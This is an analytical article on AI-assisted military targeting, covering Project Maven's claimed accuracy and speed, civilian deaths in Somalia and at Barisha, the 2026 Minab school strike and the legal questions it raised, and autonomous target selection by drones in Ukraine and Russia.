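An operator cannot rely on the software to detect its own errors. In 2021 the US Air Force tested a different targeting AI. It was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

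More recent claims about Maven's performance do not include error rates. CSIS writes that, by all accounts, Maven has improved dramatically since the 2023–24 exercises. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how well Maven had performed in the war with Iran, which began in February 2026.

### Speed and staffing

The most widely repeated claim about Maven is Probasco's report that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Probasco's team watched one exercise and interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors who had worked on the system. The comparison is about targeting efficiency, and the corps achieved this result in exercises, where no civilians were at risk.

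Army leaders hoped to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. If 20 people divided that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. That is longer than the 20 seconds an Israeli officer described spending on a name from Lavender, but the 72 seconds may have to cover identification, legal checks and the choice of weapon.

In the war with Iran, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before the platform existed. According to Breaking Defense, Stanley credited Maven with supporting strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Central Command says AI has cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced Maven's computer-vision models, told Manson that language models had increased the speed of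 targeting another fivefold.

Most of these claims are about output and come from officials who run or use the programme. Manson cautioned that the first day's total was not necessarily the result of AI. Planners can also prepare targets long before a war, so that total does not show how quickly staff can find and check new ones.

CSIS argues that the platform can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. This is plausible given Cukor's estimate that analysts previously spent 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. Commanders could use the hours saved to check each target more thoroughly, or to attack more targets. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's view that, as the process accelerates, staff are gradually losing the chance to confirm what it produces. The military replies that commanders always make the final decision. Manson considers that answer insufficient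 unless the public also knows how much time the commanders had and whether they were more inclined to doubt the machine or themselves.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, the monitoring group Airwars and The Intercept published a study of what happened to civilians after Maven's first deployment. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), the journalist Namir Shabibi uses Manson's reporting to date Maven's arrival at Baledogle airbase in Somalia to December 2017, and compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The table shows the figures as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), with deaths per strike added.

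| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 | × 2.4 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | × 3.2 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | × 1.3 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 additional deaths reflect the higher rate, and a single strike that killed 19 people would be enough to explain them. The share of strikes that harmed civilians is also based on small numbers, about nine strikes in the first period and just over 30 in the second, so the difference between the two shares could easily have arisen by chance.

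Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let more junior commanders approve strikes. Either change could increase both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, even without new software.

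Although the available counts were made with different methods, the timing of American strikes on Somalia suggests that the White House largely determined their number. Dave DeCamp of Antiwar.com, as reported by Common Dreams, counts 48 strikes in President Obama's eight years. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Somalia* timeline lists 35 air and drone strikes in 2017 alone, and Maven could not have had any effect for nearly all of that year. The timeline lists 45 for 2018. DeCamp counts 63 in 2019 but only 51 in President Biden's entire four years, although Maven was spreading through the American military during that time.

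Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the military has not disclosed which strikes used AI. Some strikes may not have used it, since the operators in Somalia initially disconnected the software. The data therefore cannot show whether Maven caused any of the additional deaths, prevented others or made no difference. However, neither total deaths nor deaths per strike fell after Maven arrived, which weakens confident claims that it made American strikes safer.

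The number of deaths is disputed. Airwars gives minimum figures for strikes it attributes to the United States. US Africa Command told The Intercept (2020) that its operations in Somalia had caused only two civilian casualties in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in April 2018.

### The Barisha strike

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack in Syria in which a detection by Maven led to deaths. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most of their surveillance was aimed at the compound, but Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

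A passenger named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. It blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. Maven's part in the strike became public only with Manson's book in 2026.

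The software correctly identified a vehicle, but "vehicle" is not a legal category. Someone still had to overcome the presumption of civilian status and decide that this one was a military objective or that its occupants were fighters. Troops have good reason to fear enemy reinforcements during a raid, and the car may have seemed more threatening because nobody had noticed it. There is no public account of what else the commander knew.

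If Barakat's account is true, Maven flagged a car that might otherwise have driven on unnoticed, and a person then wrongly decided to attack it. Better detection can therefore increase civilian harm when it brings more people to a commander's attention without helping the commander tell who they are.

### The case that such software spares civilians

Advocates argue that software that detects people faster will save lives. Their starting point is reasonable, because the Pentagon has attributed most collateral damage incidents to misidentification, and analysts cannot notice civilians in footage they never watch. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

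The most specific evidence comes from a drone strike that American forces were about to launch when an analyst noticed a shepherd in view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him. When the Maven team later ran the same video through its software, it detected him in less than a second. In a real strike, the extra 39 seconds could give a crew time to hold fire, as the duty to cancel an attack requires. But this is a single recording, and a model that flagged every rock and bush would also have found the shepherd. Judging the benefit would require knowing how often the software raises false alarms in similar footage and whether crews keep paying attention to it.

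Other arguments rest on what might have happened. During the withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, an American drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the civilians would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. This assumes that the software would have recognised the danger to them in time and that the crew would have believed it. Another team member, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". But in the figures published in 2024, human analysts were considerably better than the machine at identifying objects. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's account of the reply includes no supporting data.

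A Google engineer who opposed Maven complained that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Kraus replies that software can save lives by quickly spotting civilians whom people might miss, but thinks the overall effect is unclear, partly because efficient targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes. Based on the Somalia figures, deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep the total at 25 with 153 strikes instead of 64.

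The Pentagon could test the advocates' claim by running current software on video from past strikes that investigators have examined. It could then count how often the software detected civilians the crew had missed and how often it raised a false alarm. Such a test depends on reliable investigations of who died. Air Force Times reports that in early 2026 the Pentagon cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

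## The strike on the Minab school, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a US strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026) calls it the deadliest reported strike of the war. American staff had used the Maven Smart System to help prepare that day's targets, and US databases listed the building as part of a naval base. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November, so most public information about the planning comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

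### The morning of the attack

US officials say the strikes on Iran began at 9.45 a.m. local time. The governor of Hormozgan province said the school was attacked an hour later, according to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). In that hour, teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to ask them to collect their children early. Many parents had not yet arrived when the school was hit. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, between 170 and 264 students were present.

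The school stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader. Some pupils were the children of officers at the base, and others came from local families. Satellite images taken after the strike show signs of at least seven explosions along a line about 325 metres long, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Airwars (2026) reports that at least two missiles hit the school and the pharmacy next to it.

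The missiles appear to have hit what the planners aimed at. TribLive reported in early March that Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, had studied images of the compound and told reporters that every building, including the school, had taken a "picture perfect" hit. He thought the most likely explanation was "target misidentification", which the Joint Chiefs of Staff blame for most collateral damage incidents.

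### Counts of the dead

Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, so outsiders could not count the victims at the site. Airwars spent months matching names from public sources. By early July it had identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults, including 26 school staff and five parents. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran also reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The local prosecutor's figures are almost the same (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026).

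| Who counted | Children | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Minab's prosecutor | 120 | 156 |
| Airwars | 123 named | 157 named, up to 168 in all |
| Iranian state media, soon after the attack | Not given | 168 |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported in July | 168 | 182 |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | 150 students | Not given |

One version gives 168 as the total number of people killed, and another gives it as the number of children killed. That confusion may explain the highest totals. American news reports have used figures from 165 to about 180. The Airwars count is the most reliable because it is based on identified people, but it is a minimum. Airwars also estimates that 95 to 111 people were injured.

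### An old entry in the target database

The school building had once belonged to the base. According to a Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), new separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

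US databases still listed the compound as an IRGC facility. The main database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), a decades-old catalogue of foreign military sites overseen by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Its replacement, MARS, uses AI but was years behind schedule, so targeting still depended on MIDB. According to the Turkish outlet Harici, both systems indicated that information needed updating before use.

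One American analyst had noticed the change and in 2019 logged remarks about the site in a digital tool that was not linked to the MIDB. A US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school, but that the people who later developed the target did not know it was one.

A no-strike list is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. But Bryant said that when he worked at the Pentagon, his colleagues knew the list was out of date. Work on updating it then stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible. It is not publicly known whether the school was ever on the list.

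The wrong label could also have distorted the collateral damage estimate. If analysts believe a building houses IRGC personnel, they have no reason to look up a school's population density, and the estimate can come out low even with more than 100 children inside. The Pentagon has not published its estimate for Minab. Images from 2018 already showed the playground, so planners either did not examine newer images closely or relied on ones far older than 90 days, the age past which the method calls for a warning to the commander.

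### What officials blamed, from March to September

President Trump at first blamed Iran, saying that its munitions were "very inaccurate". On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. Two sources told Reuters (2026) the same day that the officials who prepared the target had apparently used old intelligence.

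Early reports had also suggested that the language model Claude helped choose the school. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* corrected this, saying that a chatbot had apparently played no decisive role. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* went further, attributing the error to people and old data. It pointed out that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. In April, the law professor Rebecca Crootof took a similar view in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026). She discussed Minab alongside two American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and the 2021 drone strike in Kabul.

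The June explanation concerned the databases. Bloomberg reported that investigators had found the analyst's 2019 remarks, and the Los Angeles Times carried the story, which The Decoder summarises. The March explanation was that the military lacked up-to-date information about the site, but by the June account someone in American intelligence had it and it never reached the people who needed it. The Defense Intelligence Agency did not directly address the flaws in its databases and pointed to its analysts' thorough work.

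In July, CNN cited three sources who said senior officers had received repeated warnings that the intelligence behind potential targets needed rechecking (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Two of the sources said commanders had bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). On this account, the commanders went ahead knowing that the data might be wrong.

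Bloomberg published the fullest account on 18 September, based on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) sets out the officials' account. They described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, and overreliance on Maven by some people at US Central Command. Staff had entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours took minutes. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is unclear why.

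Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. A Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation and declined to comment further. More than 120 House Democrats had asked Hegseth in March what part Maven and other AI tools played, and the Pentagon had not answered publicly.

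These explanations mostly complement one another. Nobody has disputed the March finding that the data was old, and the later reports describe why nobody corrected it or caught it in time. "Humans, not AI" was always a doubtful way to divide the blame, because people decided what to put into Maven and how far to trust its output. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on Minab. That is very likely, but the person could still have relied too much on software.

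### Silence taken as clearance

If the September account is right, part of the failure was an error of omission, in which people did not look for a problem because the software had not reported one. Maven recommended the compound and gave no warning about the age of the record. Staff who expected a warning about stale records could take the lack of one to mean that the record was sound. But if Maven had no such check, it would have given no warning even if the record was ten years out of date.

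An invented example shows how much this expectation matters. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target records are wrong, and a program flags 90% of the wrong records with no false alarms. It flags 18, so only two of the 982 unflagged records are wrong. An unflagged record then has about a 0.2% chance of being wrong, down from 2%. If the program does not check the records at all, the chance stays at 2%. Users who believe they have the first program when they have the second will underestimate the chance of error about tenfold, and may skip checks they would otherwise have made.

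Accepting the recommendation was also an error of commission, since Maven recommended the site and people acted on it. But requiring a person to approve every recommendation would not have corrected the belief that someone or something had already checked the record.

Reasonable evidence suggests that Maven did not check for stale records. Palantir says that identifying deficiencies in the intelligence was not its job, and it added a check for stale records after the strike. A simple check would almost certainly have revealed the school, which had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

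The evidence that staff relied on the absence of a warning from Maven in this case is much weaker. Anonymous officials told Bloomberg that "some users" expected warnings, but nobody has said publicly that those users handled the Minab record. Staff who failed to notice a school also have a motive to tell investigators that they thought the software would catch it. It is also unclear whether they would have checked the site themselves if they had known that Maven would not, since more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours and they may not have had time.

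If, as the July account says, the databases contained warnings and commanders received repeated messages about old intelligence, a lack of warnings was not the problem. Both accounts could still be true if commanders knew in general that many records were old, while staff saw the Minab record on a Maven screen with no warning attached. It is also unclear whether Maven displayed the databases' notices that records needed updating. On present evidence, overreliance probably contributed to the strike, but old data and haste might have been enough to cause it without Maven.

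### The people who might have checked

The Pentagon had recently dismissed most of the staff whose job was to look for such mistakes. In 2022, after the 2021 strike in Kabul, it launched the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, which called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time mapping of where civilians were. Congress also directed the creation of a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which worked on the no-strike lists. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026).

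By the time of Bloomberg's report, the teams working on civilian harm across the Pentagon had shrunk by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the launch. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work.

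The cut could make reviewing targets much slower. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of 1,000 targets, looking up its location on a public map and comparing an old satellite image with a recent one, the list would take about 83 hours. That is a little over one working day for ten people, or about two working weeks for one person.

Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the staff cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. This is plausible, but the record had been wrong since about 2016, and the larger staff had not corrected it while the new programme was running. They might still have caught the error in a final review if commanders had asked for one and given them time. In September,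 critics told a hearing in Washington that targeting may now be too fast for people to verify (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

The military has also been slow to learn from the strike. American forces normally assess a strike in three stages. Within a week of the Minab strike, the first two stages indicated that the United States had hit the school. The third, in which analysts usually review all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July, according to Cohen. A US official replied that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage. An officer from outside Central Command submitted the investigation's findings in April. But three sources said Central Command let only a handful of officers see the details, although other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

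Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon and the State Department on civilian harm, considers this kind of review more important than whether a human or a machine makes the decision. He told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up the same error. If nobody assesses the results, the military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

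### What changed in Maven

After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies. They are an improvement because, according to Lewis, militaries "rarely ask for civilian harm prevention features in AI tools" and therefore do not get them.

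There are no public figures for how many wrong records the new check finds or misses, or how often it raises a false alarm. The check can find a contradiction only if the software can access both pieces of information. In Minab, the note that contradicted the database was in an unconnected tool. If every connected source had copied the same old entry, there would have been no contradiction to find.

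According to The Decoder, some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically against services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. This would probably have worked in Minab, but it would work less well where public maps are poor, as they may be in a rural area or a refugee camp. An enemy could also label a barracks as a school online, so a school listing should prompt a closer look but not settle what the building is. The Pentagon has since announced an initiative on agentic AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

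A warning helps only if people act on it. If the new check flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, staff would have to investigate 50 cases on the busiest day of a war. Commanders under that pressure reportedly bypassed warnings in February. The check may also strengthen the habit of treating the absence of a warning as clearance, which contributed to the error. Before the strike, staff who did this were mistaken about what Maven did. Now they have some reason to trust it, and they may examine unflagged targets even less carefully. To avoid this, the platform could list the sources it has compared, with their dates, and indicate clearly when it has found nothing recent.

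### Whether the attack was unlawful

A school, even one beside a base, is a civilian object unless the enemy uses it for military action. The pupils were civilians, including those who were officers' children. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* finds nothing to suggest that the military was using any part of the building. The duties of distinction and precaution bind the United States as customary law.

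The main defence of the strike is that it was a good-faith mistake. The law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them at the time, and an honest, reasonable error about a target is not in itself a violation. Nothing made public shows that the people who approved the strike knew children were inside. Al Jazeera has argued that the targeting was probably deliberate, partly because the school had been clearly separate from the base for at least ten years. That separation shows that planners could easily have recognised the school, but not that they did. The database reports offer a simpler explanation, and the Associated Press's source says that the target developers did not know.

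Good faith is not enough, however, if the attacker failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch (2026) said in March that the preliminary findings pointed to a breach of the laws of war rather than a "blameless mistake". The facts strongly support this view. The target was a fixed site that had been in American records for years, and checking it required only a recent image or a web search. The United States and Israel also chose when to start the war, so it is difficult for them to argue that they lacked time.

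The need to hit many targets at once in an opening attack, before the enemy disperses its forces or fires back, can justify haste against missile launchers or ships. It is a weaker reason for failing to check a building, which cannot move. The duty to verify applies to each target separately, so a commander could not meet that duty by citing a low overall error rate, such as one wrong target in 1,000. Nobody has published an error rate for that day's strikes.

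In September, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran went further than Human Rights Watch had in March, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Even an attack with a precise missile is indiscriminate in law if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective. According to Torpey's account, the mission found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this failure "went beyond mere negligence". It concluded that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. The Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity.

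"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The Defense Department declined to comment on the report, and a senior administration official told Bloomberg that "the United States does not target civilians". This denial of deliberate attacks does not address the mission's finding of recklessness.

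Recklessness depends on what people knew, so the difference between the July and September accounts matters legally. If commanders bypassed warnings about out-of-date target records to save time, they consciously took a risk, though a general warning about old data may not have made them aware of a substantial risk to civilians at this site. If staff sincerely believed that Maven had checked the record, their error looks more like negligence. The United States may be responsible in either case, because a state's duty to verify covers the whole process, including databases that fail to pass on an analyst's note. Convicting an individual of a war crime would require proof of what that person knew and intended, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough.

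Central Command ordered an administrative inquiry known as a 15-6, which usually includes sworn statements or interviews and can lead to disciplinary action (Reuters, 2026). Its interviews could show which warnings reached which officers. The Pentagon took less than a month after the 2021 Kabul strike to accept responsibility and give details of its operations. Members of both parties in Congress have asked for a full account of Minab. Hegseth said in the summer that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right", and Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be a conclusive one.

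## Target recognition on drones in Ukraine

Many small attack drones in Ukraine find their targets during the flight, whereas planners in Minab took a building from a database. The drones use a camera and a cheap onboard computer that recognises objects, and on some of them the software can also choose what to attack. When it does, people make most of the judgement about distinction before take-off, by deciding what the software looks for and where.

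### Holding a target and choosing one

With terminal guidance, also called last-mile guidance, the pilot marks a vehicle on the video feed and the software keeps the drone flying towards it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The software can do this by following a patch of the image without identifying what the patch shows. The pilot alone decides whether the vehicle is a lawful target.

Automatic target recognition sorts objects in the drone's camera image into classes, such as tank, truck or person. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews, divides this into detecting, classifying and tracking an object. The software may then wait for the pilot's approval or attack by itself.

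*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) treats last-mile targeting and wholly autonomous attack as separate problems, because criticisms of one military system do not always apply to another. But one drone can often do both. The Bumblebee, made by a company of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, identifies a target from a stored database and flies into it with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). An officer of Ukraine's Azov corps says in TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* that its long-range drones can recognise and attack a target without an operator, but that the corps's policy is for a person to decide; a commander could change that policy without changing the drone.

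Even terminal guidance makes it harder to fulfil the duty to cancel an attack. One Ukrainian kit, ZIR, locks on from 1 kilometre away and can operate by itself at up to 3 kilometres. At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone takes 36 seconds to cover 1 kilometre and 108 seconds to cover 3. If the link has failed, nobody can call off the attack in that time, even if children climb out of the targeted vehicle.

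A pilot's approval is also a weak check if it comes before the pilot has a clear view of the target, because the pilot is then relying on the software's label. Martyshchenko, in *Знайшов – уразив* ("Found it, hit it"), quotes praise for software that puts a square around a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see.

### An object class in place of a legal category

In simplified form, a drone that selects its own target attacks when

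1. the object belongs to a class on its target list,
2. the confidence score is above a minimum,
3. the object is inside a set area, and
4. the time allowed for the attack has not run out.

Some drones apply only some of these conditions. Arkin's ethical governor also checked for protected places and estimated harm to bystanders, neither of which is on this list. An object class is a proxy for a military objective, and some classes are better proxies than others.

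| Class | When an attack may be lawful | What the camera may not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | Nearly always | That it is an abandoned wreck whose destruction offers no advantage |
| Truck | If it serves the enemy's forces | Whether it carries shells or flour |
| Car or minivan | If fighters are using it | Whether the passengers are soldiers or evacuees |
| Person | If a combatant or a civilian directly taking part in hostilities | Civilian status, a disabling wound or an attempt to surrender |
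| Propane tank | If it contributes to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage | Who uses the fuel |

A high confidence score that an object is a truck does not establish that the truck is a military objective. If software recognised every truck perfectly and attacked each one, it would be wrong 70 times on a road where 30 of 100 trucks carry military supplies, but only twice near the front, where perhaps 98 of 100 are military. Whoever sets the area in which the software may attack is therefore judging, as a legal matter, that practically every object of that class inside it is a military objective.

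The time limit determines how long the drone may rely on that judgement. A short flight by a quadcopter leaves little time for the situation to change. The American-made Hornet has a range of up to 200 kilometres, according to the Kyiv Independent, and would need two hours to fly that far at 100 km/h. By then, civilians may have started using a road that was empty at launch. An operator with a working video link can notice them, but a drone without one depends on what people knew before take-off.

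ZIR's classes include infantry, civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and air defence systems. Recognising civilian cars could help a drone avoid or attack them, depending on how its users set the target list. Some software may also rank targets. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes a Ukrainian general claiming that Russia's MS001 drone "selects the highest-value one". If so, someone had to decide in advance what makes a target valuable, much as Arkin's laboratory graded military necessity.

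### Hit rates, painted trucks and jamming

The best-known performance figures come from CSIS, which reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. Ukrainian forces could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures come largely from people who make or use the drones, and who expected a hit within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point.

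Better guidance could spare civilians by reducing the number of drones that fail and may explode elsewhere. At a 15% success rate, destroying ten targets takes about 67 drones, 57 of which fail. At 75%, it takes about 13, three of which fail. But better guidance does not prevent a drone from accurately hitting the wrong vehicle.

Much less data on recognition is public. Developers have extended the usual recognition range in combat from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre, but neither army has published how often its software confuses one class of object with another. Fog, snow, darkness and dense streets make recognition harder, and Maven's accuracy also fell sharply in bad weather.

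To deceive the software, both armies use decoys such as inflatable tanks, and Russian crews have painted trucks with white zebra stripes. Ukraine's defence ministry says its software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026). There are no public figures for how well the stripes or the decoy checks work. A decoy mainly wastes a drone, while successful camouflage lets a military truck escape. The danger to civilians is that if developers lower the minimum score for marking a target to catch more striped trucks, the software will probably mark more civilian vehicles too.

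Jamming is the most common argument for autonomy, but it mainly supports terminal guidance, which overcomes jamming once a person has chosen a target. It supports letting software choose the target only when the link fails before the pilot has found one. The Azov officer estimated that electronic warfare makes up only about 10% of efforts to stop drones. Russia also uses nets, interceptor drones and people with shotguns along important roads. Azov's long-range drones can use satellite links, so jamming may matter more for cheaper drones near the front.

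### Attacks in which software chose the target

In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, described a test from two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Toggweiler's *Ukraine* reports that the drones also destroyed a truck. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed". The drones had no video feed or other link to an operator.

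Nobody watched the attack by the ten autonomous drones. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that people later flew other drones over the area, saw the bodies and concluded that the autonomous drones had killed the men. This is weak evidence, because other weapons were also killing soldiers there. It also gives no error rate, since nobody has publicly accounted for everything the ten drones attacked or missed.

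If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the boundary of the area was the main legal safeguard. It could protect civilians if there were none inside the area, but it could not protect wounded or surrendering soldiers, who are most likely to be at the front. A Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS had seen only drones on the battlefield, and no Ukrainian soldiers until he surrendered. A soldier cannot surrender to a drone that has no link to an operator and no way to recognise a white flag. Scholz and Galliott have proposed veto software that would check for a white flag.

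The evidence about a Russian attack in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is stronger. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that operators programmed a Molniya drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was to choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building, according to The Insider, and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men.

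Investigators found no antenna for contact with an operator on one Russian drone. It had flown in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). This suggests that nobody was steering it, but a drone can also fly to fixed coordinates without a radio link. The main evidence that software chose the target is unencrypted code on the onboard computer. Ukrainian officials say this code included the types of object to attack. Reporters saw the same kind of computer in two other drones, and its manufacturer, Nvidia, confirmed the model. The Ukrainian account is credible, although the public has not seen the code.

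The software may have worked as its developers intended when it searched for propane tanks. People had chosen to target a petrol station and a class of object that is normally civilian. Unless Russian planners had evidence that the station was a military objective, they had broken the rule of distinction before the drone took off. Better recognition would not have corrected that choice, and it might not have saved the three people, because they died when the drone hit a wall.

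Local officials told Kramer that Russia had also aimed autonomous drones at military recruitment centres, which have a much clearer military role. Ukrainian intelligence now reports that Russia has long-range drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets, according to *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 study by Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN. A wrong choice can kill many more people when the warhead is larger.

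Ukraine is also testing software in Russian-occupied Crimea that selects targets independently. According to Meduza, former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov disclosed the tests, and no deaths from them had been reported by late August. But in June, Small Wars Journal reported that Ukraine's rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. The tests may fall under an exception, but Ukraine has not publicly explained how they fit the rule.

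### Reasons to keep or remove the operator

The Azov officer said they keep an operator because "we do not want to over rely on the artificial intelligence". Another Ukrainian commander told reporters that people always make the key decisions in his unit and take great care to avoid civilian casualties. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, a Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone (2026) that the Minab strike had exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. People approved that strike, so keeping an operator is not enough unless that person can recognise a mistake.

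Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to change its rules. He is building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only for the last step. If the targets are attack drones, this is one of the easier cases for autonomy because they have nobody on board, though falling wreckage can still hurt people below.

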